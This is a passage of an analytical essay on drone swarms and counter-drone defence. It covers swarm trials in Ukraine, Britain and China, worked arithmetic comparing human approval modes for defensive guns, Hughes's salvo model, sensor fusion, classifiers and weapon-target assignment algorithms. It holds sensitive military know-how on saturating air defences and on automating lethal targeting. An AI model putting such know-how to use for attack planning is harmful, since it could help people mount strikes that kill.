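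The British Army is at an earlier stage. In 2026 it completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. Dstl, which ran the project with industry, says the purpose was to learn how swarms could support tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance, and does not mention weapons. A group of companies led by Applied Intuition supplied one of the two versions of the swarm. At a demonstration by that company's British arm, Janes was told that the aim was for one operator to supervise several autonomous systems.

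China has shown more spectacular machines. In a 2022 test, dozens of Chinese drones found their way through a bamboo forest, though The Cipher Brief points out that they were not under fire. At an air show in November 2024, China exhibited the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that can reportedly carry up to 100 smaller drones. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes it as still in development. The exhibit doesn't establish that any military unit has the aircraft, or that the drones it releases can coordinate. Chinese light shows, which people sometimes cite as a preview of an attack on Taiwan, are entirely pre-programmed, as Tollast notes.

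Getting from a demonstration to regular use can take a long time. The United States released more than 100 small drones from fighter jets in 2016 and said the drones had made decisions collectively. Nine years later, analysts told the Journal that Ukraine's army was the first they knew of to use swarms regularly in combat.

The table sorts the strikes and strike trials by who or what made each decision.

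| Case | Route | Coordination | Target | Moment of strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type mass attack | Planners | None in flight | Planners | On reaching the coordinates |
| Piloted drone with terminal guidance | Pilot, then software | None needed | Usually the pilot | Software |
| Swarmer group in Ukraine | Software, within the operator's zone | Software | Operator gives the command to engage | Software |
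| Swedish demonstration | Software, within a human-drawn area | None, with one drone | Software | Software |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Planners | Apparently none | Software, at a station people chose | Software |

In none of these cases, except possibly the Bakhmut test, did software both coordinate the drones and choose their targets. Software may also have done both for a group of drones that Israel said it used in 2021 to find and attack militants in Gaza, but the public accounts of both events don't give enough detail to tell.

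### The sceptics' case

Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do and underestimate how much drones depend on other weapons. He contends that in practice drones work as teams that people direct remotely. He also disputes the assumption that autonomous weapons will favour the attacker.

Much of the evidence from Ukraine supports him. Swarmer's drones need a planner, an operator and a navigator. Operation Spiderweb used 117 partly autonomous drones, by Tollast's count, but still relied heavily on human direction. Ground robots also depend on other forces. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian operation in which heavy drones carried the robots behind Russian lines and electronic warfare units held off Russian drones during the advance.

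The Zaporizhzhia strike counts against the claim about remote direction, because nobody could have directed that drone after launch. But the drone flew to one petrol station and hit the wrong target, so the strike is weak evidence that King underrates swarms.

Other specialists expect true swarms but don't think they have arrived. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the components existed but that "none of it has really come together yet". He doubted that a swarm could adapt when its situation changed. Mike Studeman, a retired American admiral, called true swarms "probably a bridge too far today" for complex operations, though he found the existing technology already frightening. Tollast wrote in 2026 that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. In November that year, LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Від весільного дрона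 до рою* still described swarming as the next step.

The officer's hundred missions don't contradict Tollast. At three drones each, that is about 300 flights, and Ukraine built more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Other units used the software too, but even a hundred times as many flights would be a small number compared with that output.

### Does an attack need to be a swarm?

An attacker can saturate a defence without a swarm by timing the launches of a hundred simple drones so that they arrive together. Joey Gagnard, a former US Army chief warrant officer, said of a terrorist attack inside the United States that "you wouldn't need very smart drones". Tollast argues that dozens of drones under one operator could soon use up the ammunition of Arena, a Russian system that protects tanks by shooting down projectiles close to the vehicle. Bendett's worst case for a war over Taiwan is 10,000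 medium-range drones launched at an American carrier group, and he worries about how many China could build.

Coordination would still help the attacker. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS describes a swarm that finds air defences on its way, sends some drones to draw their fire, and gets the rest through the gap. Drones on pre-set routes could do this only if the planners already knew where the defences were. A swarm might therefore need fewer drones for the same result, and its attack would be harder to predict. These advantages are a good reason to prepare for swarms, but present attacks can saturate a defence without using them.

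### Number, speed and autonomy

The number of drones is clearly the largest part of the present threat, though the available figures don't allow us to calculate its exact share. Russia sent 227 drones at Ukraine in one attack in early November 2026, according to UNN. The largest group that the Ukrainian officer reported being flown in combat with Swarmer's software had eight drones.

Speed is the smallest part of the problem, at least with drones. Scaleout's drone flew at roughly 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, which is slower than a car on a motorway. Defenders may still have very little time if someone launches such drones from just outside the fence, but that is because the distance is short.

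Drones that choose their own targets are still rare. The Zaporizhzhia strike and the Bakhmut test together killed five people, if both accounts are right, while Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians. Terminal guidance is much more common, though it is unclear how many drones have it.

Autonomy also increases the number of drones that defenders have to shoot down. A jammer can stop many piloted drones at once without anyone aiming at them, but defenders have to hit each drone that needs no signal. Suppose a hundred drones attack a base and jamming would normally stop sixty, leaving the crew forty to shoot down. If all hundred can navigate and find their targets by camera, the crew has to shoot down all of them, and an officer who must approve every engagement has two and a half times as many decisions to make in the same amount of time.

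## How much time does a defender have?

Whether an officer can keep up with an attack depends on how many decisions it requires and how much time it leaves for them. A simple formula gives the time:

time available = (detection range − minimum range) ÷ speed

The detection range is how far away the drone is when the defenders first notice it. The minimum range is the closest it can get before they must stop it, because a drone hit any closer could still crash into the target and explode. If the defenders notice a drone 2 kilometres away, must stop it by 200 metres, and it flies at 20 metres a second, they have 1,800 ÷ 20 = 90 seconds.

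The table shows the same calculation for three types of drone, using a minimum range of 200 metres for each. Scaleout's test drone flew at about 20 metres a second, a plausible speed for a small quadcopter. The detection ranges and the speeds for a propeller-driven Shahed-type drone and a jet-powered one are round figures for illustration.

| Drone | Speed | Detection at 2 km | Detection at 5 km | Detection at 10 km |
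|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | 20 m/s | 90 s | 240 s | 490 s |
| Shahed-type drone | 50 m/s | 36 s | 96 s | 196 s |
| Jet-powered drone | 150 m/s | 12 s | 32 s | 65 s |

A slow drone can leave a defender less time than a fast one, because slow drones tend to be small and radars detect small objects at shorter range. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance to the target, so if a quadcopter reflects a hundredth as much energy as a Shahed, the radar will detect it at roughly a third of the range. A crew that detects the Shahed at 10 kilometres and the quadcopter at just over 3 would have a little more than three minutes for the Shahed and about two and a half for the quadcopter.

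These times are upper limits for a drone that flies straight at its target. The crew also has to track and identify the drone, and the crew's shells or interceptors take time to reach it.

### Twenty drones and one gun

Suppose twenty drones fly towards a base together at 40 metres a second. The crew sees them 2 kilometres away and must stop them before they come within 200 metres, which leaves 45 seconds. The base has one gun, which takes 3 seconds to shoot down a drone, and one officer, who takes 10 seconds to make a decision. To keep things simple, the gun never misses and can hit the drones as soon as the crew sees them.

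With full autonomy, which here means that the gun fires without waiting for anyone, it shoots down 45 ÷ 3 = 15 drones. Under raid-level approval, the officer takes 10 seconds to decide about the whole raid, which leaves the gun 35 seconds, enough for 11 drones.

Under per-target approval, the officer must approve each target separately before the gun fires. The officer can consider the next drone while the gun fires at the current one, so the approvals come after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The fourth drone falls at 43 seconds and the fifth approval would come too late, so the base stops 4 of the 20 drones. If the officer waits to see each result before considering the next drone, the base stops only 3.

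A second gun doesn't help with per-target approval, because the first is already idle for 33 of the 45 seconds. With full autonomy or raid-level approval, it doubles the defence's capacity, which is enough to stop all twenty drones. Earlier detection helps in every mode. If the crew notices the drones at 4 kilometres, it has 95 seconds, and one gun can stop all twenty with full autonomy or raid-level approval, and 9 with per-target approval.

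Real guns sometimes miss, so suppose each 3-second attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The average number of drones that one gun shoots down with 2 kilometres of warning then falls to 10.5 with full autonomy, 7.7 with raid-level approval and 2.8 with per-target approval, if the officer has to approve every new attempt. It would be better to let the gun keep firing at an approved drone until the drone is down, because this raises the per-target average to about 3.7 and uses only time the gun would otherwise spend waiting.

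| Situation | Full autonomy | Raid-level approval | Per-target approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gun, detection at 2 km | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Two guns, detection at 2 km | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| One gun, detection at 4 km | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| One gun, detection at 2 km, 70% of attempts succeed | 10.5 | 7.7 | 2.8 |

Misses also reduce how much a second gun helps. With a 70 per cent success rate, two guns would shoot down an average of about 19 drones with full autonomy, but only about 15 with raid-level approval. A defender using raid-level approval would need a third gun to average nearly 20.

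### What ten seconds are worth

The arithmetic supports the second step of the argument for autonomous defence, that people cannot keep up if they must approve every engagement separately. It gives much less support to removing the officer altogether. Compared with having the officer approve the response to a whole raid at once, full autonomy saves only one 10-second decision, and the defenders can gain those 10 seconds in other ways.

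Drones flying at 40 metres a second cover 400 metres in the 10 seconds a crew takes to decide. A crew that notices them at 2.4 kilometres and gives raid-level approval will shoot down 15, the same number as an autonomous gun with 2 kilometres of warning. The extra range a crew needs is the drones' speed multiplied by the decision time, which is 200 metres for the quadcopter, 500 for the Shahed and 1,500 for the jet. Because the power a radar needs rises with the fourth power of its range, extending the same radar's range from 2 to 2.4 kilometres takes about twice the power, and doubling it to 4 kilometres takes sixteen times as much. It might be cheaper to put another sensor further out.

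Better sensing can help a defence a great deal even when software assigns all the targets. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated a swarm attack in which software assigned defending drones to attackers, based partly on how soon each attacker would reach the protected zone. The defenders neutralised 99.9 per cent of the attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6 per cent with uncertain sensing. But the simulated defenders flew faster than the attackers and had secure radio links, advantages that a real defence may not have.

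Per-target approval is much harder to make workable. The officer would need 203 seconds to deal with all twenty drones, so they would have to be noticed more than 8 kilometres away. Five officers could do it in 45 seconds if each had a gun and they divided the drones without overlap, but that is a lot of people and guns for one raid of twenty cheap drones.

Suppose the gun reaches only 1 kilometre, rather than as far as the crew can see. The drones take 25 seconds to fly from 2 kilometres to 1, and by then the officer has already approved firing on the whole raid. The gun then has 20 seconds to fire and shoots down 6 drones, the same number as it would with full autonomy. With per-target approval it shoots down 4, since the officer can approve two drones before they come within reach. Noticing the drones earlier would not raise the total above 6. To stop more, the base would need more guns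 or a longer-range weapon.

These results depend heavily on the assumed approval time of 10 seconds. An officer who needed 3 seconds for each drone could stop 14 under per-target approval, almost as many as the autonomous gun. But approving an attack on twenty objects at once is a more serious decision than approving one on a single object. If it took 30 seconds, the officer could stop only 5 under raid-level approval.

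### How long operators take

Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) write in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* that operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond. The three work at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and draw on trials of several manufacturers' counter-drone systems. They use "decision latency" to mean the delay between detection, the operator's understanding of what is happening, and action.

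They found that equipment causes part of this delay. Sensors may refresh slowly, systems from different manufacturers may exchange data slowly, and designers may bury important controls in menus. In the trials, operators saved time when one click on a track turned a camera towards the object. Having the latest picture, the object's recent path and any radio identification in one place also helped. This suggests that better screens could speed up decisions while still leaving them to people.

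Doroftei and colleagues want evaluators to measure how long operators take to acknowledge an alert, start tracking the object and verify what it is while tens of objects are on the screen. A measured time would be a much better basis for the worked example than an assumed 10 seconds.

False and duplicate alerts add to the operator's work. Shephard's interview *Creating a decision advantage* warns about systems that generate "ten alerts for one object", which would mean 200 alerts for a raid of twenty drones. The interview gives no measurements, and its sponsor, the defence company L3Harris, sells a system meant to fix the problem.

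Interruptions also take up time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research on people who work with robot swarms, cites a finding that a person may need up to 7 seconds to return to an interrupted task. One radio call could use up most of the time the officer has for a decision.

Some of the delay would remain even if nobody had to approve anything. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coastal defence against an intruding drone. A radar and a radio receiver must both detect the target, within 3 seconds of each other, and a camera must then confirm it before a mission can go ahead with a human supervisor's authorisation. In the simulation, the camera's limited coverage delayed the confirmation. An autonomous defence that required the same evidence would also have to wait for the camera. Skipping the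 camera would save time but make the defence more likely to fire at the wrong thing.

Laboratory experiments often set the decision time in advance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at West Point and members of the public either 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft with some or all of their features obscured. These limits reflect what the researchers considered a demanding pace, but they don't measure how long a trained operator needs.

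More work can also make people less accurate. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) had people classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. The participants had a rule to follow but still made errors under time pressure. The researchers estimated from an initial experiment how performance changed with the number of objects, then used the estimates to decide which objects a person should look at.

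In their method, software examines every object first and refers only some of them to the person. It calculates a score for each:

R(p, w) = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the person decides

Here p is the software's estimate of the probability that the object is hostile, and w is the number of objects the person has to judge. The expected loss from the person's decisions should rise with w, because a busier person makes more mistakes. The software refers the objects with the highest scores to the person.

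In one example, missing a hostile object carries a penalty of 12 units and wrongly calling a harmless one hostile carries a penalty of 8. If the software estimates that an object has probability p of being hostile, the expected penalty is 12p for calling it harmless and 8(1 − p) for calling it hostile. The software chooses the lower of the two, so its expected penalty is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.4. The person should therefore look first at objects whose estimated probability of being hostile is about 40 per cent. In a second experiment, this method did significantly better than one that decided how much to refer without using data on the particular objects.

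### A general model of saturation

Naval analysts worked on saturation long before cheap drones. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, developed a simple model of battles in which warships fire missiles at each other in salvoes. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the defender's losses from one salvo as:

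ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

The symbols mean:

- A, the number of attacking units;
- α, the number of well-aimed missiles that each attacking unit fires;
- B, the number of defending units;
- b₃, the number of those missiles that each defending unit can destroy;
- b₁, the number of hits that put one defending unit out of action;
- ΔB, the number of defending units that the salvo puts out of action.

ΔB cannot fall below zero or exceed B. If the defenders fire back, the mirror-image equation ΔA = (βB − a₃A) ÷ a₁ gives the attackers' losses. Here β is the number of well-aimed missiles each defending unit fires, a₃ is the number of those missiles each attacking unit can destroy, and a₁ is the number of hits that put one attacking unit out of action. A base that only shoots down drones doesn't need the second equation.

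The attack saturates the defence when αA, the number of accurate weapons, is greater than b₃B, the number that the defenders can destroy. Hughes assumes that nothing gets through before that point and that every further accurate weapon hits, so the number of leakers is αA − b₃B.

His model does not include time, so b₃, the number of drones each defending unit can stop, has to be calculated from the time budget. In the example of twenty drones, αA is 20 and B is 1, representing one base with one gun. With full autonomy, b₃ is 15 and 5 drones get through. With raid-level approval, b₃ is 11 and 9 get through, and with per-target approval, b₃ is 4 and 16 get through.

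Suppose six hits would put the base out of action. Five leakers would damage it but leave it working, and nine would close it, so the 10 seconds for raid-level approval decide the outcome. If the defenders build shelters that raise b₁ to ten, the base survives nine hits as well. Hughes complained that naval studies concentrated on firepower and paid too little attention to the number of ships and how many hits each could take. Someone who compares approval modes only by the number of drones shot down could make the same mistake.

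The fuller version of the model multiplies b₃ by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the defenders' alertness and one for their training. Waiting for approval has the same effect as being less alert. In the example, raid-level approval is equivalent to an alertness of 0.73 (11 ÷ 15), and per-target approval to 0.27.

Saturation also depends on the attackers arriving together. The U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991) credits Jeffrey Cares, a student of Hughes, with the principle that salvoes act as pulses of combat power instead of wearing a force down continuously. If the twenty drones came into view 10 seconds apart, the officer could approve every engagement and the gun would shoot them all down.

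Hughes did not claim that his model could predict battles. It helps to show which quantities matter, but nobody knows most of their values in advance. It also uses averages, and a gun that hits 70 per cent of the time on average will do better on some nights than on others. Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, allows for this by replacing the fixed numbers with random ones. For the autonomous gun that averages 10.5 drones, the standard deviation is about 1.8, so a result of 8 or 9 would not be unusual.

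Cares tested the salvo model against 275 battles in a naval wargame. According to Hughes, the results differed from the model's predictions partly because ships fired at the same targets and hits were unevenly distributed. Two guns at a base could waste shots in the same way, so a second gun will double the number of drones shot down only if the crew or software divides the targets well between them.

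The exact point of saturation is hard to calculate for a real swarm. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated 50 attackers against between 1 and 70 defenders and looked for the smallest number of defenders that made the loss of the protected unit very unlikely. That number depended on the mathematical model of losses, so a planner who buys just enough guns to reach a calculated threshold may have too few.

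### Surprise, friendly aircraft and attacks from several sides

Extra sensors and guns cannot always replace full autonomy. Suppose the twenty drones appear from behind a row of trees 600 metres away, giving the defenders 10 seconds. An autonomous gun shoots down 3 drones, but a gun that needs approval of any kind shoots down none, because the officer is still deciding when the time runs out. With these speeds and decision times, a gun that needs approval shoots down none whenever the drones appear less than 720 metres away. More guns would not help unless they could fire without waiting for approval. A longer-range radar would not help if it could not detect drones behind the trees, though a sensor on the other side of the trees might.

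The strongest argument for full autonomy is therefore a surprise attack at short range, even if stopping 3 drones out of 20 is a weak defence. The officer could also give permission in advance, by switching the gun to automatic fire when intelligence suggests an attack is likely. That takes no time during the attack, but it means approving targets that nobody has seen yet.

A single approval covering everything in the sky would be reckless if some of the objects near the base are the army's own drones or a rescue helicopter. Checking for them can be slow. Defense-Aerospace's *RAND and Joint Counter‑UAS Office Run Six Exercises on Homeland Drone Defense* describes a proposal for an operations centre that could match drone registrations with live tracks in under 30 seconds. Even if the centre met that target, the check could take up to two-thirds of a 45-second warning.

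Kaza and colleagues suggest referring only the doubtful objects to the officer, which could save much of this time. Suppose that seventeen of the twenty objects are clearly attacking drones and three are doubtful. The officer approves the seventeen together in 10 seconds and then spends 10 seconds on each of the other three, finishing at 40 seconds. Meanwhile, the gun fires at the clear targets and still shoots down 11 drones. This works only if the software correctly identifies the doubtful objects. If it wrongly classifies the helicopter as a clear target, the officer won't review it separately.

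Extra guns are a more expensive solution when attacks can come from several sides. A base with one gun on each of its four sides may be able to use only one of them if all twenty drones come from the north. It needs eight guns to have two on whichever side is attacked. Letting the existing guns fire without approval saves 10 seconds on every side and may require only new software, which could make it the cheapest option. A radar that covers all directions can also provide earlier warning on every side, but a hill or a building may block its view on one side.

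Raid-level approval also saves less time if the attack is split up. Suppose five drones approach from each of the base's four sides, and the officer approves each group separately, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The guns on the first three sides have time to shoot down all five of their drones. The gun on the last side has 5 seconds and shoots down one, so the base stops 16 of the 20 drones. Autonomous guns would stop all 20, and so would guns under raid-level approval if the officer could recognise the four groups as one raid and approve them together.

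## What does software do in a defence against a swarm?

The example of twenty drones and one gun assumed that the crew knew there were twenty drones, could tell them from birds, and aimed every shot at where the drone would be. In a modern counter-drone system, software does most of this work before anyone decides whether to fire. Some of that software learns from examples, but much of it uses mathematics that predates these drones.

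### One track for each object

A radar measures distance well and direction less well, while a single camera does the opposite. A radio receiver may identify a drone's model from its control signal, if the drone transmits one, and microphones can pick up an engine hidden behind trees. Sensor fusion combines their data into one track for each object, a running estimate of where it is and where it is going.

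The software first has to work out which sensor reports come from the same drone. Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres a second and the radar reports once a second. The software predicts that the drone will be 40 metres further on at the next report, and looks for an echo near that point to add to the drone's track. If two drones fly side by side, each echo may fit both tracks, and the software can swap the tracks or merge them. Defenders may waste a shot if one drone has two tracks, or shoot down one drone without realising that another sharing its track is still flying.

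There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match twenty echoes to twenty tracks. The software can find the best one without trying them all. It can score each pairing of an echo with a track, for example by the distance between the echo and the track's predicted position, and then find the set of pairings with the lowest total using the Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955.

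When two sensors measure the same thing, the software gives more weight to the more precise one:

combined estimate = (m₁ ÷ s₁² + m₂ ÷ s₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ s₁² + 1 ÷ s₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two measurements and s₁ and s₂ are their typical errors. If microphones put a drone 1,900 metres away, give or take 100, and a radar puts it at 2,000 metres, give or take 10, the radar measurement gets a hundred times the weight of the microphone measurement and the combined estimate is 1,999 metres. The microphones hardly change the estimate, but the crew may have used them to decide where to point the radar.

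Extra sensors help most when they fail independently. Suppose a camera and a set of microphones each miss one drone in ten. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one drone in a hundred. But on a foggy, windy night each might miss half the drones, and together they would miss a quarter.

### Telling drones from birds and friendly aircraft

An object's speed and flight path give the software some clues about what it is. Its radar echo gives another, because spinning propellers change the echo's frequency in a different pattern from flapping wings. A classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, can combine many such clues and give a probability for each kind of object.

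Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when drones are rare. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of drones and mistakes 1 per cent of birds for drones. If 1,000 birds and 2 drones pass a base in a day, it will report about 12 drones, of which 10 are birds. In the migration season, with 10,000 birds a day, the same classifier would raise 100 false alarms a day. During a raid of 200 drones and 1,000 birds, roughly 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Automatic fire is therefore much less likely to hit the wrong thing during a raid than on a quiet day, which is a good reason to switch it on only when there is other evidence of an attack.

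A drone's payload is harder still to identify. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated an attack in which sensors estimate each drone's explosive power. The most powerful drones make up 10 per cent of the swarm, medium drones 30 per cent and weak ones 60 per cent. The sensors correctly identify 70 per cent of the most powerful drones, but they also mislabel 30 per cent of the medium drones and 10 per cent of the weak ones as powerful. A report of a powerful drone is therefore correct only about 32 per cent of the time (0.07 ÷ 0.22). Palmas chose these error rates for the simulation and did not measure them on real sensors.

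Friendly aircraft can identify themselves by radio. But a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, and automatic defences have killed friendly aircrews. An aircraft's equipment may be broken or switched off, and many small drones carry none. The software can also compare tracks with known flight plans, as long as someone has entered the plans and the pilots keep to them.

### Unfamiliar drones, weather and decoys

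A basic classifier can only choose between the categories it has learned. If engineers trained it on birds, quadcopters and Shahed-type drones, and an enemy sends a drone with flapping wings, it will still divide 100 per cent probability between those three categories, and might report a bird with 90 per cent confidence. That figure reflects how closely the object resembles the training examples, and may be of little use when the examples included nothing of its kind.

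Engineers can have the software detect unfamiliar objects and refer them to an officer. This works well for one such object, but if the enemy launches fifty drones of a new design, the officer gets fifty referrals at once and must again approve each target individually.

Smaller changes to a drone, such as a quieter propeller, a new engine or a coat of paint, can also cause a classifier to miss it. Fixed rules fail in this way too. A rule that flags objects flying at about 50 metres a second will miss a jet-powered version that flies at 150. But an engineer can see which rule failed and change the number. A classifier usually needs more training on new examples, and then someone has to check that it still recognises the old drones. A classifier trained on varied examples may still handle many small changes that would defeat a rule.

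Bad weather makes it harder for software to recognise even the drones it was trained on. Fog removes detail from a camera image, rain adds echoes to a radar picture, and wind noise can cover the sound of an engine. Heavy fog challenged even Scaleout's models for detecting vehicles, which are much larger than a quadcopter. Training on foggy images helps only if the camera image still contains enough detail to recognise the drone.

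A decoy works even if the classifier identifies its shape correctly. The attacker builds a cheap drone that looks like an armed one but carries no warhead, perhaps with a reflector that strengthens its radar echo. A camera cannot see inside the drone to check for a warhead. The defenders may be able to estimate from wreckage what share of the drones that look armed are decoys, but they will often have to shoot at all of them. If their software tries to ignore decoys, the attacker can make armed drones look like decoys.

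### Which weapon for which drone

Once the software has identified the drones, it has to rank them. Palmas lists some common rules, such as engaging the closest drone first or giving priority to drones that are heading for important sites. But a ranking doesn't settle which effector should engage which drone, or whether two should engage the same one. This is the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard form:

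minimise Σᵢ aᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

The symbols mean:

- aᵢ, the value of target i, such as the damage the drone would do if it got through;
- pᵢⱼ, the probability that one shot from weapon j destroys target i;
- xᵢⱼ, the number of shots that weapon j fires at target i, which must be a whole number;
- Πⱼ, the product over all the weapons, and Σᵢ, the sum over all the targets.

Weapon j cannot fire more shots across all targets than its supply, Dⱼ. Since 1 − pᵢⱼ is the target's chance of surviving one shot, the product is its chance of surviving all of them. If one shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a drone and another has a 70 per cent chance, the drone survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. This assumes that the shots are independent, which they aren't if, say, both weapons rely on the same faulty track.

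Suppose a base has a gun and an interceptor drone, with time for one shot each. Drone A is heading for a fuel store and has a value of 10. Drone B is heading for a workshop and has a value of 8, but it is jet-powered and the interceptor will struggle to catch it. Drone C is heading for an empty hangar and has a value of 3. The chances of success are:

| | Drone A (value 10) | Drone B (value 8) | Drone C (value 3) |
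|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Interceptor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

There are nine possible plans. If the gun fires at B and the interceptor goes after A, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.3 for A, 8 × 0.3 for B and 3 for C, which adds up to 8.4. The same calculation for every plan gives:

| | Interceptor at A | Interceptor at B | Interceptor at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun at A | 11.6 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
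| Gun at B | **8.4** | 14.92 | 13.6 |
| Gun at C | 11.3 | 16.7 | 18.12 |

The best plan uses the interceptor on A, the most dangerous drone, and the gun on B. The gun is the better weapon against A, but the interceptor is nearly as good against A and almost useless against B, so the gun makes more difference against B.

The best plan also lets drone C through, because somebody decided beforehand that the hangar was worth 3. If they had valued it at 7, the gun would fire at C and let B through. If the defenders thought there was an 80 per cent chance that A was a decoy, they would reduce A's value from 10 to 2, and the interceptor would go after C. The software can find the best plan for a set of values, but people have to choose those values, and if they choose wrongly, the plan will be wrong even if the mathematics is good.

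### Why exact solutions get difficult

If every weapon fires once, the number of plans is the number of drones raised to the power of the number of weapons. Ten weapons and twenty drones give about 10 trillion plans. A computer checking a billion plans a second would take almost three hours to check them all. With twenty weapons and fifty drones, it would take about 300 million billion years.

Some methods can rule out most plans without checking them, but the problem is still hard in general. According to *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved the problem NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, and most experts doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the product in the formula, because the value of a second shot at a drone depends on the first. Norkin shows that if each drone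 gets exactly one shot, the formula becomes linear and much easier to solve.

A base may not face the worst cases. A 2007 paper, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and almost optimal ones for up to 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) presented a faster exact method in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*. Computers can therefore solve the problem for a raid of realistic size. But the software needs a new plan whenever a shot misses or a new drone appears, and drones flying at 40 metres a second cover 120 metres in three seconds.

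It is quicker to accept a good plan than to find the best one. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known method that repeatedly makes whichever single assignment reduces the surviving value most. In the example, it would first point the gun at A, which cuts the surviving value by 8, and then send the interceptor after C. That leaves an expected surviving value of 11.2, a third more than under the best plan. The example was chosen to make this method perform poorly, and the method often comes close to the best plan.

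Norkin replaces the product with a sum of logarithms, then approximates the resulting curve with straight lines. Standard software for linear problems can then find an answer, and adding more lines makes it more precise. He also shows how to require a minimum chance of hitting certain targets, which would suit a base where a particular drone must not reach the fuel store.

The defenders can also save ammunition by checking the result of each shot. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of success, firing three at once destroys the drone 97.3 per cent of the time. Firing up to three one by one, and stopping after a hit, has the same chance of success but uses only about 1.4 shots on average. It also takes longer, so a crew that is short of time may have to use more ammunition.

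Mammadov and colleagues focus mainly on weapons that have no central computer, because an enemy could destroy one or overload its links. In their method, each weapon platform has the values of the targets but only its own chances of hitting them. It calculates how much each of its possible shots would add and bids for the best one. The platforms then exchange bids over the network, settle conflicts and simultaneously accept all the bids that don't conflict. The team reports better solutions with less communication than two earlier methods, but only in simulation. None of these assignment methods uses machine learning.

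### A program that learned to prioritise

Palmas, of the company Artificial Twin, tested whether a program could learn to prioritise better than a rule written by a person. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher scores.

In Palmas's simulation, 50 drones with top speeds of 10, 20 or 30 metres a second attack an area with three protected zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Four effectors defend it. They need time to turn towards each target and half a second to recharge after firing. The program chooses a target for each effector. It loses points whenever a drone hits a zone, and the penalty depends on the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. After training the program for 80 million steps, Palmas ran 500 simulated attacks to compare it with random choices and with a rule that weighs each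 drone's explosive power, its distance from the zones and the zones' importance.

| | Hand-written rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, as a share of the maximum | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time effectors spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Weapon utilisation | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The learned policy reduced the damage by 22 per cent, but it is unclear how much of that was due to learning. The published rule gives each drone a single score that leaves out the drone's speed and where each effector is pointing. The learned policy received the effectors' angles and the drones' recent positions, which show how the drones were moving. A better rule that used the same information might have closed much of the gap. Palmas did not compare the policy with a method that solves the weapon-target assignment problem, which would have been a harder test.

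Palmas presents the program as an adviser whose suggestions an operator can approve or change. In this scenario, however, the drones start only about 100 metres from the effectors, a distance they would cover in five seconds at 20 metres a second. An officer who took 10 seconds to decide could not approve even one suggestion in time.

### A calculated defence with a guarantee

Pandey and Muniraj wrote their software's rules by hand instead of training a model. In their simulation, which showed how much a defence depends on good sensing, six defending drones face ten attackers. The software scores each attacker by how soon it could reach the protected zone, how close it is, how likely it is to enter the zone in the next few time steps, and how central it seems to be in the swarm's network. It then matches defenders to attackers with the Hungarian method and limits how often they switch targets,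 because a drone that keeps changing course wastes time.

They also proved an upper bound on the average time the defenders need to neutralise every attacker. If A attackers face D defenders, and A is at least as large as D, the average number of decision rounds after detection is at most:

(A − D) ÷ (Θ × D) + (1 + ln D) ÷ Θ

Θ is the smallest share of the available engagements that the defenders carry out in any round, multiplied by the lowest probability that an engagement succeeds. If D is the number of defenders, they remove on average at least Θ × D attackers per round while there are at least as many attackers as defenders, and at least a share Θ of the remaining attackers per round after that. With ten attackers, six defenders and a Θ of 0.5, the bound is about 7 rounds.

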